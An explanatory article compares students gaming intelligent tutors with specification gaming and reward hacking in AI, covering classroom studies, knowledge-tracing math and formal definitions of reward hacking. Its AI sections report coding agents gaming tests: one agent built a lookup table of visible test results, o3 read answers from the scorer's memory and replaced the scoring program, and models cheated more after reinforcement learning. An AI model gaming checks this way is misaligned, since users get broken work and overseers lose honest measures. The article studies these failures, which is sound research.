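# Student gaming of intelligent tutors compared with specification gaming in AI

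## Intelligent tutors, gaming the system and specification gaming

An intelligent tutoring system, or tutor for short, is software that guides a student through problems, checking each step, offering hints and keeping an estimate of the student's skills. Some students get through the exercises without learning the material, by guessing rapidly or by clicking for hints until the answer appears. Education researchers call this gaming the system. AI researchers call a similar problem specification gaming, or reward hacking, when an AI system scores well on its stated objective without achieving what its designers intended. In both cases the designers relied on a proxy, an easily measured stand-in (such as problems completed or tests passed) for the goal they cared about. Tutor designers encountered the problem decades ago and tried many of their remedies on real students.

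### One problem, done three ways

*The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2006) describes a tutor as two nested loops. The outer loop picks a task, usually a problem with several steps. The inner loop runs once for each step, meaning each entry the student makes on the way to a solution.

Suppose a tutor gives immediate feedback, as the widely used Algebra Cognitive Tutor does, and a student has to solve 2 + 3x = 20, an equation from one of VanLehn's examples. A student who knows the method enters 3x = 20 − 2, then 3x = 18, then x = 6, and the tutor marks each line correct. Another student adds the 2 and the 3 and enters 5x = 20. The tutor marks that line wrong, and the student can ask for help.

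Tutors usually give help as a short series of increasingly specific hints. For this equation, the first hint might be that x has to stand alone, and the next that subtracting 2 from both sides removes the 2. The last, which tutor designers call the bottom-out hint, gives the line to enter, 3x = 20 − 2, so that a stuck student can finish the problem. Many tutors then choose the next problem using mastery estimates, which are calculated probabilities that the student knows each skill, and keep the student in a unit until those estimates are high enough.

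A student can also finish the problem by hint abuse. Without trying a step, the student clicks through the hints too fast to read them and copies 3x = 20 − 2 from the last one, then does the same for the next two lines to complete the exercise. Systematic guessing also works. The student types x = 1, x = 2, x = 3 and so on until the tutor accepts x = 6. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor offers an unrequested hint after two wrong steps in a row, but the student can ignore it and type the next number.

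A tutor infers skill from answers that are right on the first try, so its mastery estimates should stop a guesser from moving on. But Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* that a student who kept guessing long enough could still advance without learning, for two reasons. The tutor eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, whose answers the student has already seen. Teachers also reported moving slow students to the next lesson to keep them from falling too far behind the class.

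Students who click rapidly through hints may still be trying to learn. LearnLab's *Help abuse*, an entry on a learning-research site, notes that these students typically study the last, or bottom-out, hint for some time. In *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) argued that some of them use this hint as a worked example, a finished solution from which they try to understand the method. Their model used response times to distinguish good use of the hint from bad, and it predicted learning. Students whose recorded clicks are the same can therefore learn different amounts.

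Students can game human tutors too. VanLehn recalls suspecting, as a volunteer tutor in college, that some of his students pretended not to understand so that he would give them the solution. He doubts that any form of help, however well designed, is safe from misuse.

### How the behavior got its name

Baker, who was lead author on the 2004 paper, writes in the retrospective *Gaming the System* that Tait, Hartley and Anderson published the earliest known report of the behavior in 1973. Their students received computer-aided instruction by teletype, a typewriter-like terminal. Researchers reported the behavior again in the 1990s, but they named particular forms of it. The term "hint abuse," for instance, goes back to work by Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger in 2000. Some researchers and teachers called the behavior as a whole "sleazing," a word coined by a high-school student, but most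 publications avoided it because it sounded pejorative.

Baker wanted a better term, could not think of one and held a contest. Desney Tan, later a researcher at Microsoft, won it with "gaming the system." Two papers introduced the term in 2004. It covered both guessing and hint abuse, and it connected them with research on other institutions, such as work on how English health-care providers gamed their official targets.

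Under the 2004 definition, students game a tutor when they get correct answers and advance by exploiting regularities in the software's feedback and help, without thinking about the material. Baker's later wording covers any educational task, which fits what researchers went on to find. Baker, Walonoski and colleagues (2008) reported in *Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* that gaming also occurred in educational games and online course forums, and that between 10 and 40% of students gamed the systems researchers had studied.

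Baker and colleagues distinguished gaming from cheating. Cheating breaks a system's rules, while gaming uses a loophole that the rules leave open. Their example was the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Test-preparation companies teach students to use the structure of SAT questions to guess better, and people generally accept this, although they do not accept cheating on the exam. Gaming a tutor is inappropriate because the student is there to learn, and using the loophole wastes that opportunity.

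### The 2004 classroom study

Aleven and Koedinger had linked students' misuse of hints to poorer learning in 2000, but nobody had yet compared gaming as a whole with the other ways students avoid work. Baker and colleagues set out to do so in five middle-school classrooms at two suburban schools in the northeastern United States. Seventy students, aged about 12 to 14, took part in every phase. They spent two class periods using a tutor that taught scatterplots, graphs that show how two quantities are related. The students had to choose suitable variables, scale and label each axis, and plot the points.

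The day before the tutor lesson, the students watched a recorded presentation of the concepts. They took the pre-test after the presentation and the post-test after the lesson, so that the scores would show the effect of the tutor alone. The researchers wrote two nearly equivalent exercises and used each as the pre-test for half the students and the post-test for the other half, so that a difference in difficulty would not be mistaken for learning.

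During the lessons, two researchers watched one student at a time for 20 seconds. They followed an order fixed before class, which kept them from turning toward whatever looked most interesting, and they watched from the corner of the eye while seeming to look at another student. Each time, they recorded one of six behaviors: working on the tutor, talking about the subject, talking about something else, doing something else alone, doing nothing, or gaming. They recorded gaming only if the student made several rapid, systematic errors or help requests within the 20 seconds. They made 563 observations, about eight per student.

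Baker tells of a colleague who saw little point in studying gaming because students in her laboratory stopped when she told them to. In the classrooms Baker's group observed, however, a student typically stopped for the teacher and resumed as soon as the teacher walked away.

The tutor worked well overall, with average scores rising from 40% before students used it to 71% after. Students spent only 3% of their time gaming the tutor, compared with 11% on off-topic conversation, and observers saw 24% of them game at least once. Yet gaming was the only off-task behavior with a statistically significant correlation with post-test scores. The correlation was −0.38, where −1 would be a perfect negative linear relation and 0 would be no linear relation. That is about as strong as the correlation between pre-test and post-test scores (0.32) and much stronger than the one for off-topic conversation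 (−0.19, not significant). After the researchers controlled for pre-test scores and general academic achievement, the correlation for gaming was still −0.34.

Low scorers might game more because they know less. All the heaviest gamers started low, so Baker and colleagues also compared them with students who started equally low and whom the observers never saw gaming.

| Group | Students | Pre-test | Post-test |
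|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy gamers (more than 10% of observations) | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Non-gamers with pre-tests of 17% or lower | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| All non-gamers | 53 | 49% | 78% |

Heavy gamers are best compared with non-gamers who began with equally low pre-test scores. Those non-gamers gained 61 points from pre-test to post-test, while the heavy gamers gained 36. Non-gamers as a whole gained 29 points, less than the heavy gamers, but only because most of them had less room to improve.

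That comparison is fragile because one group had only eight students. Its p-value was 0.10, meaning that if the two groups did not really differ, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Researchers usually require no more than one in twenty. The measure of gaming was also coarse. Observers recorded gaming in three percent of 563 observations, or about 17, which is also the number of students who gamed at all, so they probably caught most of those students only once. That is weak evidence for calling a student a "heavy gamer". The correlation across all 70 students is the more reliable result.

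Even a firm correlation would not show that gaming caused the lower scores. Nobody randomly assigned students to game, and those who gamed may have differed from their classmates in ways that a pre-test does not capture. Baker and colleagues offered two explanations and could not decide between them. The first is that gamers want to perform well more than they want to learn. They would then learn less throughout the lesson, even in the parts where they do not game, and gaming would be only a symptom. The second is that students who believe they are bad at mathematics game the steps they find hardest. Even a little gaming would then do a lot of harm, because it would replace the practice they needed most. Boredom is a less likely cause, because heavy gamers spent 15% of their time on other off-task behavior, almost the same as the 14% among non-gamers.

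Which explanation is correct matters for fixing the problem. The researchers warned that if gaming is a symptom, a tutor that prevents it may reduce gaming without affecting learning. Evaluators therefore need to test learning as well as measure gaming to tell whether a remedy worked.

### Specification gaming in AI

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI company DeepMind, defines specification gaming as behavior that meets the literal terms of an objective but not the outcome its designers intended. In one of its examples, a student rewarded for good homework grades may copy a classmate's answers without learning the material.

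Under the 2004 distinction, copying homework would usually be cheating, since most teachers forbid it. Hint abuse is arguably a better example of a loophole, because the tutor provides the answer and the student breaks no rule by asking for it.

A recent AI case has much the same structure. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with two sets of tests. While working, the agents could run the visible set, which checked the required features one at a time, as often as they liked. The researchers held back the second set, which checked the same features in combination, as a real user would need them. They measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

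One task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates code in the programming language C into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's agent Codex took the test programs it could see, ran them through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" only looked up each program in the table and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure that controlled the run kept the version with the highest score on the visible tests, so it chose the table.

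The visible tests correspond to the problems in a tutor, and the held-out tests to the post-test. A table of stored results doesn't help with a new program, just as a copied line of algebra doesn't help with a new equation. The analogy is only partial. Students who gamed heavily in the 2004 study still scored 44% on the post-test, so they had learned something. And the search procedure selected the table purely because of its score, whereas students have their own reasons for gaming, which Baker and colleagues could not determine.

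A gap between the two scores does not prove gaming. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits like the table were rare. More often, the agent had built features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database program, written without any exploit, passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. A student can likewise do badly on a post-test after an honest effort, so the 2004 study needed classroom observers as well as test scores.

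AI researchers also define the term more broadly. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report from an organization that evaluates AI models, uses "reward hacking" for any way in which a model cheats on a task. In one example, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program, and it wrote one that found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory and returned it. This resembles copying a bottom-out hint, except that a tutor offers the hint, while the scoring system did not offer the answer. In another example, o3 replaced the scoring program with one that always reported success. A student who did the equivalent by altering the tutor's records would be cheating in the 2004 sense.

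Krakovna and colleagues blame specification gaming on how designers specify the task, not on a flaw in the learning algorithm. Applied to tutors, this view would mean that the software needs fixing. Tutor designers have tried to change both the software and the students. They have delayed or withheld hints, warned students who gamed, given them extra exercises, taught them to seek help well, and redesigned whole lessons.

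## How a tutor estimates mastery, and what gaming does to the estimate

A tutor counts the problems a student has completed and estimates the student's mastery of each skill, and either measure can stand in for learning. Hint abuse and systematic guessing raise the number of completed problems, but they usually lower the mastery estimate because tutors base it on the student's first attempt at each step.

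Tutors normally count a hint request as a wrong first attempt, so a student who copies the bottom-out hint finishes the step but gets no credit for knowing the skill. A student who guesses systematically usually gets the first attempt wrong too, and reaching the right answer later does not change that. The mastery estimate is therefore harder to game than a rule that advanced students for completing problems, though by less than one might expect.

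### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Knowledge tracing is the family of methods that compute mastery estimates from a student's right and wrong answers. According to the survey *Knowledge Tracing* (2022), Corbett and Anderson introduced the standard version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, in 1994. (Corbett later worked with Baker on the 2004 classroom study.) In this model a student either knows a skill or does not. The tutor cannot observe which, so it keeps a probability, L, that the student knows the skill, and updates L at each step that uses the skill. Researchers fit four numbers for each skill from the records of earlier students:

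- Initial knowledge, L₀, is the probability that a student knows the skill before the first step.
- Learning, T, is the probability that a student who does not know the skill picks it up at any given step.
- Guess, G, is the probability of a right answer from a student who does not know the skill.
- Slip, S, is the probability of a wrong answer from a student who does.

After a right first attempt, the tutor revises L with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

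L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

The top line is the probability that the student knows the skill and does not slip. The bottom line adds the probability that the student does not know it and guesses right. After a wrong first attempt, the formula is:

L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

In both cases the tutor then allows for the chance that the student learned the skill during the step:

new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

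When L reaches a threshold, commonly 0.95, the tutor treats the skill as mastered and the student can move on.

In *Knowledge Inference*, a University of Pennsylvania lecture, Baker describes a 2008 version of the model by Beck, Chang and others. In their version, a hint request only determines which of two sets of parameters the tutor uses, rather than counting as direct evidence that the student lacks the skill. The change doubled the parameters for each skill from four to eight and did not improve predictions of students' answers.

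### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that initial knowledge is 0.3, learning 0.1, guess 0.2 and slip 0.1. After a correct first attempt, Bayes' rule gives 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66, and the learning step raises that to 0.69. If the student asks for a hint instead, Bayes' rule gives 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.56), or about 0.05, and the learning step raises that to 0.15.

| Steps finished | Estimate if every first attempt is right | Estimate if the student takes hints on every step |
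|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

The estimate for the student who knows the material passes 0.95 on the third step. For the student who takes hints, it would stay at about 0.11 even after a hundred steps with every problem completed, because at that level each hint request lowers the estimate by as much as the learning step raises it. This floor depends on the parameters, and *BEAGLE* (2026), a paper on software agents that imitate students, gives one of about 0.27 for a skill with a learning rate of 0.25.

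Even 0.11 may overestimate the student's mastery. The estimate has this floor only because the learning step assumes the student has some chance of learning from every problem step, including the copied ones. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Gong, Beck and others that found little or no improvement over time among students who gamed.

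### Getting past the threshold

A student at the floor can reach mastery by guessing right on three first attempts in a row, which raises the estimate from 0.11 to 0.43, then 0.80, then 0.951, just over the threshold. If each item has two options, a student who flips a coin will need an average of 14 items (2 + 4 + 8) to get three right in a row. Some students will pass sooner, because a wrong answer after two right ones only lowers the estimate to 0.39.

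Guessing works so well here because the model's guess probability is 0.2, while a coin flip is right half the time. Setting the parameter to 0.5 would help, because a student whose mastery estimate is at the floor would then need seven right answers in a row. A student flipping a coin has a one in 128 chance of getting any given seven items right, compared with one in eight for three items. But honest students would also need extra practice. One who started at 0.3 and got everything right would need six answers to pass instead of three.

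Real tutors can pass students on this little evidence. In *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026) replayed student records through six models to see when each would have let students advance. One set of records came from ASSISTments, a platform for practicing school mathematics. With Bayesian knowledge tracing and a threshold of 0.80, students reached mastery in 89% of cases, each case being one student practicing one skill. Those cases took 1.4 attempts on average, so most took only one.

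Students can also advance without relying on luck, in the two ways Baker and colleagues described. In the worked example, three remembered answers are enough to pass when the tutor repeats old problems. The estimate is then wrong because the tutor cannot distinguish remembering an answer from knowing how to work it out.

A teacher who moves a slow student on may be overruling an accurate estimate. Improving the formula would not prevent this, and the teacher may have good reasons, since a student stuck in one unit misses everything the class does next.

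### Gaming as data poisoning

Gaming can also affect students who never do it. Researchers fit the model's parameters to earlier students' records, so gaming in those records can distort the predictions for later students. Liu, Li and colleagues studied gaming as a form of data poisoning, a computer security term for corrupting data someone else will use to train a model.

The researchers used two sets of records, the larger from 1,709 middle-school students on ASSISTments and the smaller from 59 high-school students who used an algebra tutor for a year. They set aside a fifth of each set for testing and added simulated gaming to 5%, 25% or 50% of the rest. They trained three kinds of knowledge tracing model on the altered records and measured how well each predicted the answers in the unaltered test records.

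Their measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has 1.

| Simulated behavior | What the researchers put in the training records | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing and careless answers | Right answers changed to wrong, each after one second | −15.2% |
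| Hint abuse (ASSISTments only) | Three to five rapid hint requests, with a right answer after about half of these bursts | −1.83% |
| Systematic guessing | Several rapid wrong answers, then a right one | About 0 |

These are relative changes, so a fall of 15.2% would lower a model's score from 0.75 to about 0.64. The heaviest contamination generally lowered scores two to three times as much as the lightest. The largest fall was 28%, with half the training records altered. That is an extreme test, given that students in the 2004 study spent 3% of their time gaming.

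Liu and colleagues suggest that systematic guessing hardly affected the models because they could accommodate it. Bayesian knowledge tracing, for example, can treat the unusual pattern as ordinary guesses and slips. Liu and colleagues do not find this reassuring, since it also means that the model does not detect the gaming.

The large fall for random guessing mainly shows that wrong labels harm a model, and it gives little information about students who guess their way forward. The simulation only turned right answers into wrong ones, whereas a real guesser is sometimes right by luck, and those lucky answers inflate a mastery estimate. The short response times could not have affected the result, because the models used only the student, the skill and whether the answer was right.

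Liu and colleagues also did not measure mastery estimates, which they left for future work. They warn that a tutor may mistake a student who abuses hints for one who has mastered the skill. That could happen if the tutor gives credit for an answer copied from the hint. If it counts the hint request as a wrong first attempt, the estimate falls, as in the worked example. A steady AUC does not rule out the mistake, because a model can predict most answers well and still pass some students who know very little.

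### Repairing the estimate

One repair is to give some right answers less weight than others. The standard model has a single guess probability and a single slip probability for each skill. In 2008, Baker, Corbett and Aleven proposed calculating both separately for each action, a method called contextual guess and slip. A very fast right answer from a student who has been struggling might then count as a probable guess and barely raise the estimate.

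To build such a model, researchers first go through old records and judge each answer by the student's next two. A right answer followed by two more right answers was probably not a guess. If the next two are wrong, a guess is more likely. They then train a second model to predict these judgments from data available to the tutor at the time, such as the student's speed and use of help. In a live lesson, the tutor uses this model's predictions in the usual formulas instead of the fixed values.

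In his lecture for the University of Pennsylvania, Baker calls the effect on prediction "very inconsistent." He reports that prediction was much better in tutors for middle-school mathematics, algebra and geometry, but much worse in a genetics tutor and in ASSISTments.

Contextual guess and slip did especially poorly in genetics. *Ensembling Predictions of Student Knowledge within Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Baker, Pardos and colleagues, 2011) compared nine ways of modeling the knowledge of 76 university students, and this method came last. It scored 0.49 on a measure similar to AUC, about the same as chance, while the standard model scored 0.70. Standard estimates correlated at about 0.55 with scores on a later paper test, but the contextual estimates correlated at −0.24, so students with higher estimates tended to do slightly worse. The researchers thought the dataset might have had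 too few students and skills for the method to work. Even so, a designer could not safely add it to a new tutor without testing it there first.

A simpler fix is to require several correct answers in a row without help. The paper *Conceptual Issues in Mastery Criteria* uses this rule as its basic example of a mastery criterion, and some tutors use it instead of knowledge tracing. How well the rule stops guessing depends on the number of correct answers required in a row and the type of question. The table shows how many items a student needs on average.

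| Rule | Knows the skill (right 90% of the time) | Guesses among five options | Flips a coin between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in a row | 3.7 | 155 | 14 |
| Five in a row | 6.9 | 3,905 | 62 |

(For a run of N right answers, each with probability p, the average is (1/pᴺ − 1)/(1 − p).)

Requiring three correct answers in a row is no stricter than the worked example, where a run of three always passes. Requiring five protects much better, but it nearly doubles the work for students who know the skill, because a single typing mistake resets their count to zero. Replacing two-option questions with five-option ones protects better than lengthening the run, at least against blind guessing. Neither change stops a student who remembers the answers to repeated problems.

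Kelly, Wang and colleagues, in *Defining Mastery*, compared consecutive-correct rules with knowledge tracing on ASSISTments data. Researchers can use existing records to test how well a rule would have predicted later answers, but to find out whether students would game less under it, they need to assign students to different rules. Meng and colleagues cite one such experiment, in which Matayoshi and others randomly assigned students in the learning system ALEKS to different mastery rules. The stricter rule modestly improved what students remembered later, though the effect varied by student and subject. Better retention does not show that the rule stopped anyone from gaming.

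Stricter rules can also hold weaker students back. In the records that Meng and colleagues replayed, students with strong earlier results reached the threshold up to 3.26 times as often as students with weak ones. All the heavy gamers in the 2004 study had low pre-test scores, so a stricter rule would probably keep many of them in a unit longer. If they fell far enough behind, their teachers might move them on anyway.

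Delayed retests address a different weakness. The standard model assumes that students never forget a skill, so once a student reaches mastery, only new wrong answers lower the estimate. A tutor can check whether the student still has the skill by giving a new problem on it a week or a month later, with no hints. A student who copied the earlier answers may have forgotten them by then, and those answers wouldn't solve the new problem anyway. Zhao and colleagues did something similar with AI coding agents when they held back a second set of tests.

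The evidence for retests as a defense against gaming is indirect. The post-test in the 2004 study revealed a gap between heavy gamers and other students who started with low scores, which a count of completed problems would have hidden, but students took it right after the lesson. A retest also takes class time and cannot alone show why a student failed, since students who don't game also forget.

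### Repairing a reward model

AI developers have a similar problem with reward models, which are trained to score a language model's responses. Developers use these scores as the reward when they train the language model. The scores are a proxy for quality, and a polished but wrong answer can score well.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of responses. Each pair contained a good response and a similar one with a deliberate flaw, such as a made-up legal authority or a missing caveat. The models preferred the good response in 68 to 84% of pairs, but some did far worse on particular flaws. One model chose the good response only 21% of the time when the flawed one left out necessary caveats.

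HARVE changes the last step of the scoring. A reward model first turns a response into a long list of numbers, h, and then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, the score is w · h. The researchers found the pairs in which the reward model had preferred the flawed response and averaged the difference between the two lists of numbers. That average gives a direction that the model wrongly rewards. They repeated this for three or four types of flaw and reduced the weights along those directions:

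new w = w − αPw

Here P picks out the part of w that lies along the unwanted directions, and α sets how much of it to remove. The rest of the reward model stays the same, and no retraining is needed.

The researchers reported that models chose the good response 21.1 percentage points more often on the targeted types of flaw. Scores on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, rose by 2.4 points. All eight models improved on the targeted flaws, but there were side effects. One model improved from 46 to 83% on those flaws, but its mathematics score on RM-Bench fell from 36 to 29%.

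The closest counterpart to HARVE in tutoring is contextual guess and slip. Both methods keep most of the scoring unchanged and give less credit to answers that look good for the wrong reasons. HARVE has worked more consistently, probably in part because its designers knew which answers were bad. Lawyers wrote or revised many of the good responses, and law students checked the flawed versions. Tutor researchers have to use a student's next two answers to infer whether an earlier answer was a guess, and a student who is gaming may have guessed those as well.

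The two measures also have different effects on whoever is being scored. Training adjusts a language model directly toward responses that the reward model scores highly, so repairing the reward model changes what the language model learns. The repair may also lead the language model to exploit another flaw that the researchers had no examples of. A mastery estimate does not change a student this way. It mainly determines which problems come next, and a student who only wants to finish the current problem may not care about it. Some tutors add points or badges, which give students another measure to exploit.

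For the student who takes hints on every step, the estimate stayed at 0.11, which was roughly right. The main problem was that the tutor responded by assigning more problems with the same hints. The estimate also can't be used to identify who is gaming. A struggling student who asks for help on every step and reads each hint carefully will have the same record of first attempts, and the same 0.11, as one who clicks straight through to the answer.

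## How closely student gaming fits the definition of reward hacking

The usual definition of specification gaming leaves some cases unclear, such as a student who games the tutor but still learns something. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, which compares two ways of behaving.

### The formal definition

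A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation, such as asking for a hint whenever the tutor offers one. Write J_proxy(π) for the average score on the proxy under a policy π, and J_true(π) for the average score on the real goal. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

The definition requires a change of policy that raises the proxy while lowering the true objective. The table applies it to imaginary students who each spend a week on the same unit.

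| Student | Problems completed | Skills the tutor marks as mastered | Skills learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works each step | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Abuses hints | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Guesses and reuses remembered answers | 15 | 5 | 1 |

The number of completed problems is a hackable proxy, because switching from honest work to hint abuse raises it from 8 to 20 while lowering the number of skills learned from 4 to 1. The number of skills the tutor counts as mastered would be unhackable if students could choose only between those two policies, since the honest worker scores higher on it than the hint abuser. But the guesser scores higher than the honest worker despite learning less, so this proxy is also hackable once guessing is an option.

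Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy exists for almost any finite list of policies. They also proved that if an agent can mix policies at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does or gives every policy the same score. Suppose three study methods teach 0, 1 and 10 skills and lead students to complete 0, 9 and 10 problems. Both measures rank the methods in the same order. But a student who tosses a coin each week to choose between the worst and best methods averages 5 skills and 5 problems. Switching to the middle method raises the problem count to 9 and lowers the skills to 1.

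By this standard, practically every measure in a tutor is hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They advise limiting either the available policies or how hard the system optimizes. A tutor that withholds the bottom-out hint limits the available policies.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a looser definition based on ordinary behavior, which they call the base policy. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the goal when agents behave ordinarily. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy makes the true reward lower than it would be under the base policy. In one of their examples, average vehicle speed is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow while people drive normally.

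This version suits classrooms better because a student's gaming meets it if the student learns less than ordinary work would have taught, even if the student still learns something. The 2004 classroom study found that heavy gamers learned less than non-gamers who started equally low. However, the study compared different students, while the definition compares two policies for the same agent.

### Variants of Goodhart's law

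Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens, and tutors can supply an example of each:

- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for luck. A mastery threshold passes some students who guessed well, including students who were trying to learn.
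- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal in the usual range but not far outside it. Finishing ten problems in a lesson may be a sign of learning, while finishing sixty probably is not.
- Causal: the person relying on the measure changes it, or something connected to it, and breaks the link. A teacher who moves a slow student to the next lesson changes the student's recorded progress but not what the student knows.
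- Adversarial: someone with different goals breaks the link.

Gaming is mainly adversarial. It matches a subtype that Manheim and Garrabrant call the normal cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. In this effect, a regulator attaches an incentive to a measure, and the agent raises the measure in a way the regulator had ignored. A tutor requires students to finish problems before moving on, on the assumption that they will do the work. Students can also finish problems by rapidly clicking for hints, which the designers did not take into account.

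Early AI examples often fit other variants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper on reward models, which are trained to score responses, describes a causal case. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favor length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper calls its results unlikely to capture adversarial effects, because its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 did something close to deliberate manipulation when it replaced the program that scored its work. Student gaming is therefore closer to recent reward hacking than to the cases researchers were studying in 2022.

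### Harmful and harmless gaming

Some gaming does not seem to reduce learning. *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?*, by Baker, Roll and colleagues, used data from 102 students aged about 12 to 14, who used the same scatterplot tutor as the students in the 2004 study. The researchers trained a gaming detector, a model that infers gaming from the tutor's logs, on those logs and on classroom observations. The detector distinguished harmful gaming, which is associated with poor learning, from gaming by students who learned anyway, a distinction human observers could not make.

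Harmful gaming had a correlation of −0.33 with post-test scores after the researchers controlled for pre-test scores. Harmless gaming had no significant correlation with post-test scores. An earlier analysis found that students who gamed harmfully tended to do so on the hardest steps. Students who game on a step they already know skip practice they don't need.

The formal definition from Skalse and colleagues separates these cases in the same way, because it requires the true objective to fall. When a student clicks through a step on a skill they already know, the count of completed steps rises but learning does not change. This is an exploit, but it is not evidence of reward hacking under that definition. A tutor that punishes every rapid hint request would therefore sometimes punish students for saving time.

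### Why students game

Students bring their own goals to a lesson, and the designer may not know them. Baker and colleagues used a questionnaire, given with the pre-test, to test two explanations for gaming that the 2004 study left open: performance goals (caring more about performing well than about learning) and anxiety. Neither kind of gaming correlated with performance goals or anxiety. Students with performance goals worked more slowly than the others, with a median of 4.9 seconds per step compared with 4.4, and tended to make fewer errors.

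Harmful gaming was more common among students who disliked computers (liking them correlated with gaming at −0.19) and those who disliked the tutor (−0.20). Both correlations are weak, each accounting for about 4% of the variation, and the questionnaire measured each attitude with only one or two questions. The researchers suggested three explanations but could not distinguish them with their data: such students might doubt that a computer can give useful help, feel that it does not care whether they learn, or game as a quiet way of refusing to work.

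Gaming a tutor also mainly harms the student who does it. When an AI coding agent submits a program that passes only the visible tests, the user gets a broken program. When a student copies an answer, the designer loses little, but the student misses the practice. Students may accept that loss knowingly, for example to finish before class ends, but they still have a long-term interest in the designer's goal. A coding agent has no obvious equivalent.

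### How the behavior takes hold

A student chooses to game and can choose to stop. In reinforcement learning, the usual setting for reward hacking, a program scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An exploit that scores well therefore becomes more likely, just as a correct solution does, whether or not the model wants the reward.

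The adjustment also lasts after training ends. METR interprets cheating on its evaluations as a habit carried over from training, because models receive no reward for their scores there. By contrast, a student who games the tutor benefits immediately, usually by finishing the problem.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found evidence for this account. They compared four models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Their tests included a sales job in which honest records could not meet the quota and a data-entry job with one blank task file. All four models exploited the tests more often after training, with relative increases of 32 to 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others, perhaps because much of the training had involved code.

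Most students never game, at least as far as observers or detectors can tell, and gaming also depends on the lesson's design. AI models vary just as widely. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026), two Claude models never cheated on a set of coding tasks, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of attempts. Students and AI models differ more in how an exploit spreads. Every copy of a trained model has the same parameters, so a habit that training reinforces is present in all of them. A loophole that one student finds spreads only if that student tells classmates and they choose to use it.

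### What students say while gaming

If gaming meant disengaging, students should have little to say while doing it. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, including Baker, tested this in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) with ten university students, nine of them undergraduates. The students said their thoughts aloud while using a chemistry tutor, and a researcher prompted them if they were silent for more than five seconds.

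The researchers cut the logs into 117 clips of eight actions each and judged that 39 of them contained gaming. They separately sorted what the students said by the type of thinking it showed. Processing information included reading the question, a hint or the tutor's feedback. Planning meant describing how to solve the problem, and enacting meant announcing or explaining a specific action.

| In each clip | No gaming (78 clips) | Gaming (39 clips) |
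|---|---|---|
| Average words spoken | 74 | 105 |
| Student processed information | 24% | 46% |
| Student planned | 27% | 21% |
| Student enacted a step | 51% | 46% |
| Student noticed an error | 19% | 26% |

Students spoke about 18% more words in gaming clips, after adjusting for how much each student usually talked. They also more often moved straight from processing information to enacting a step. One student read out a hint about a molecular weight of 32.04 grams, wondered whether the number belonged in the numerator, and decided to "just put 3204 here."

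Zhang and colleagues interpret gaming as misdirected self-regulation. Self-regulated learning is the cycle in which a student defines a task, plans, acts and adjusts after mistakes. On their account, a student who games still monitors feedback and reacts to errors, but aims to get the answer accepted rather than to learn. They call this "self-regulated non-learning," a phrase from earlier work. If they are right, tutors should both discourage exploits and help students plan.

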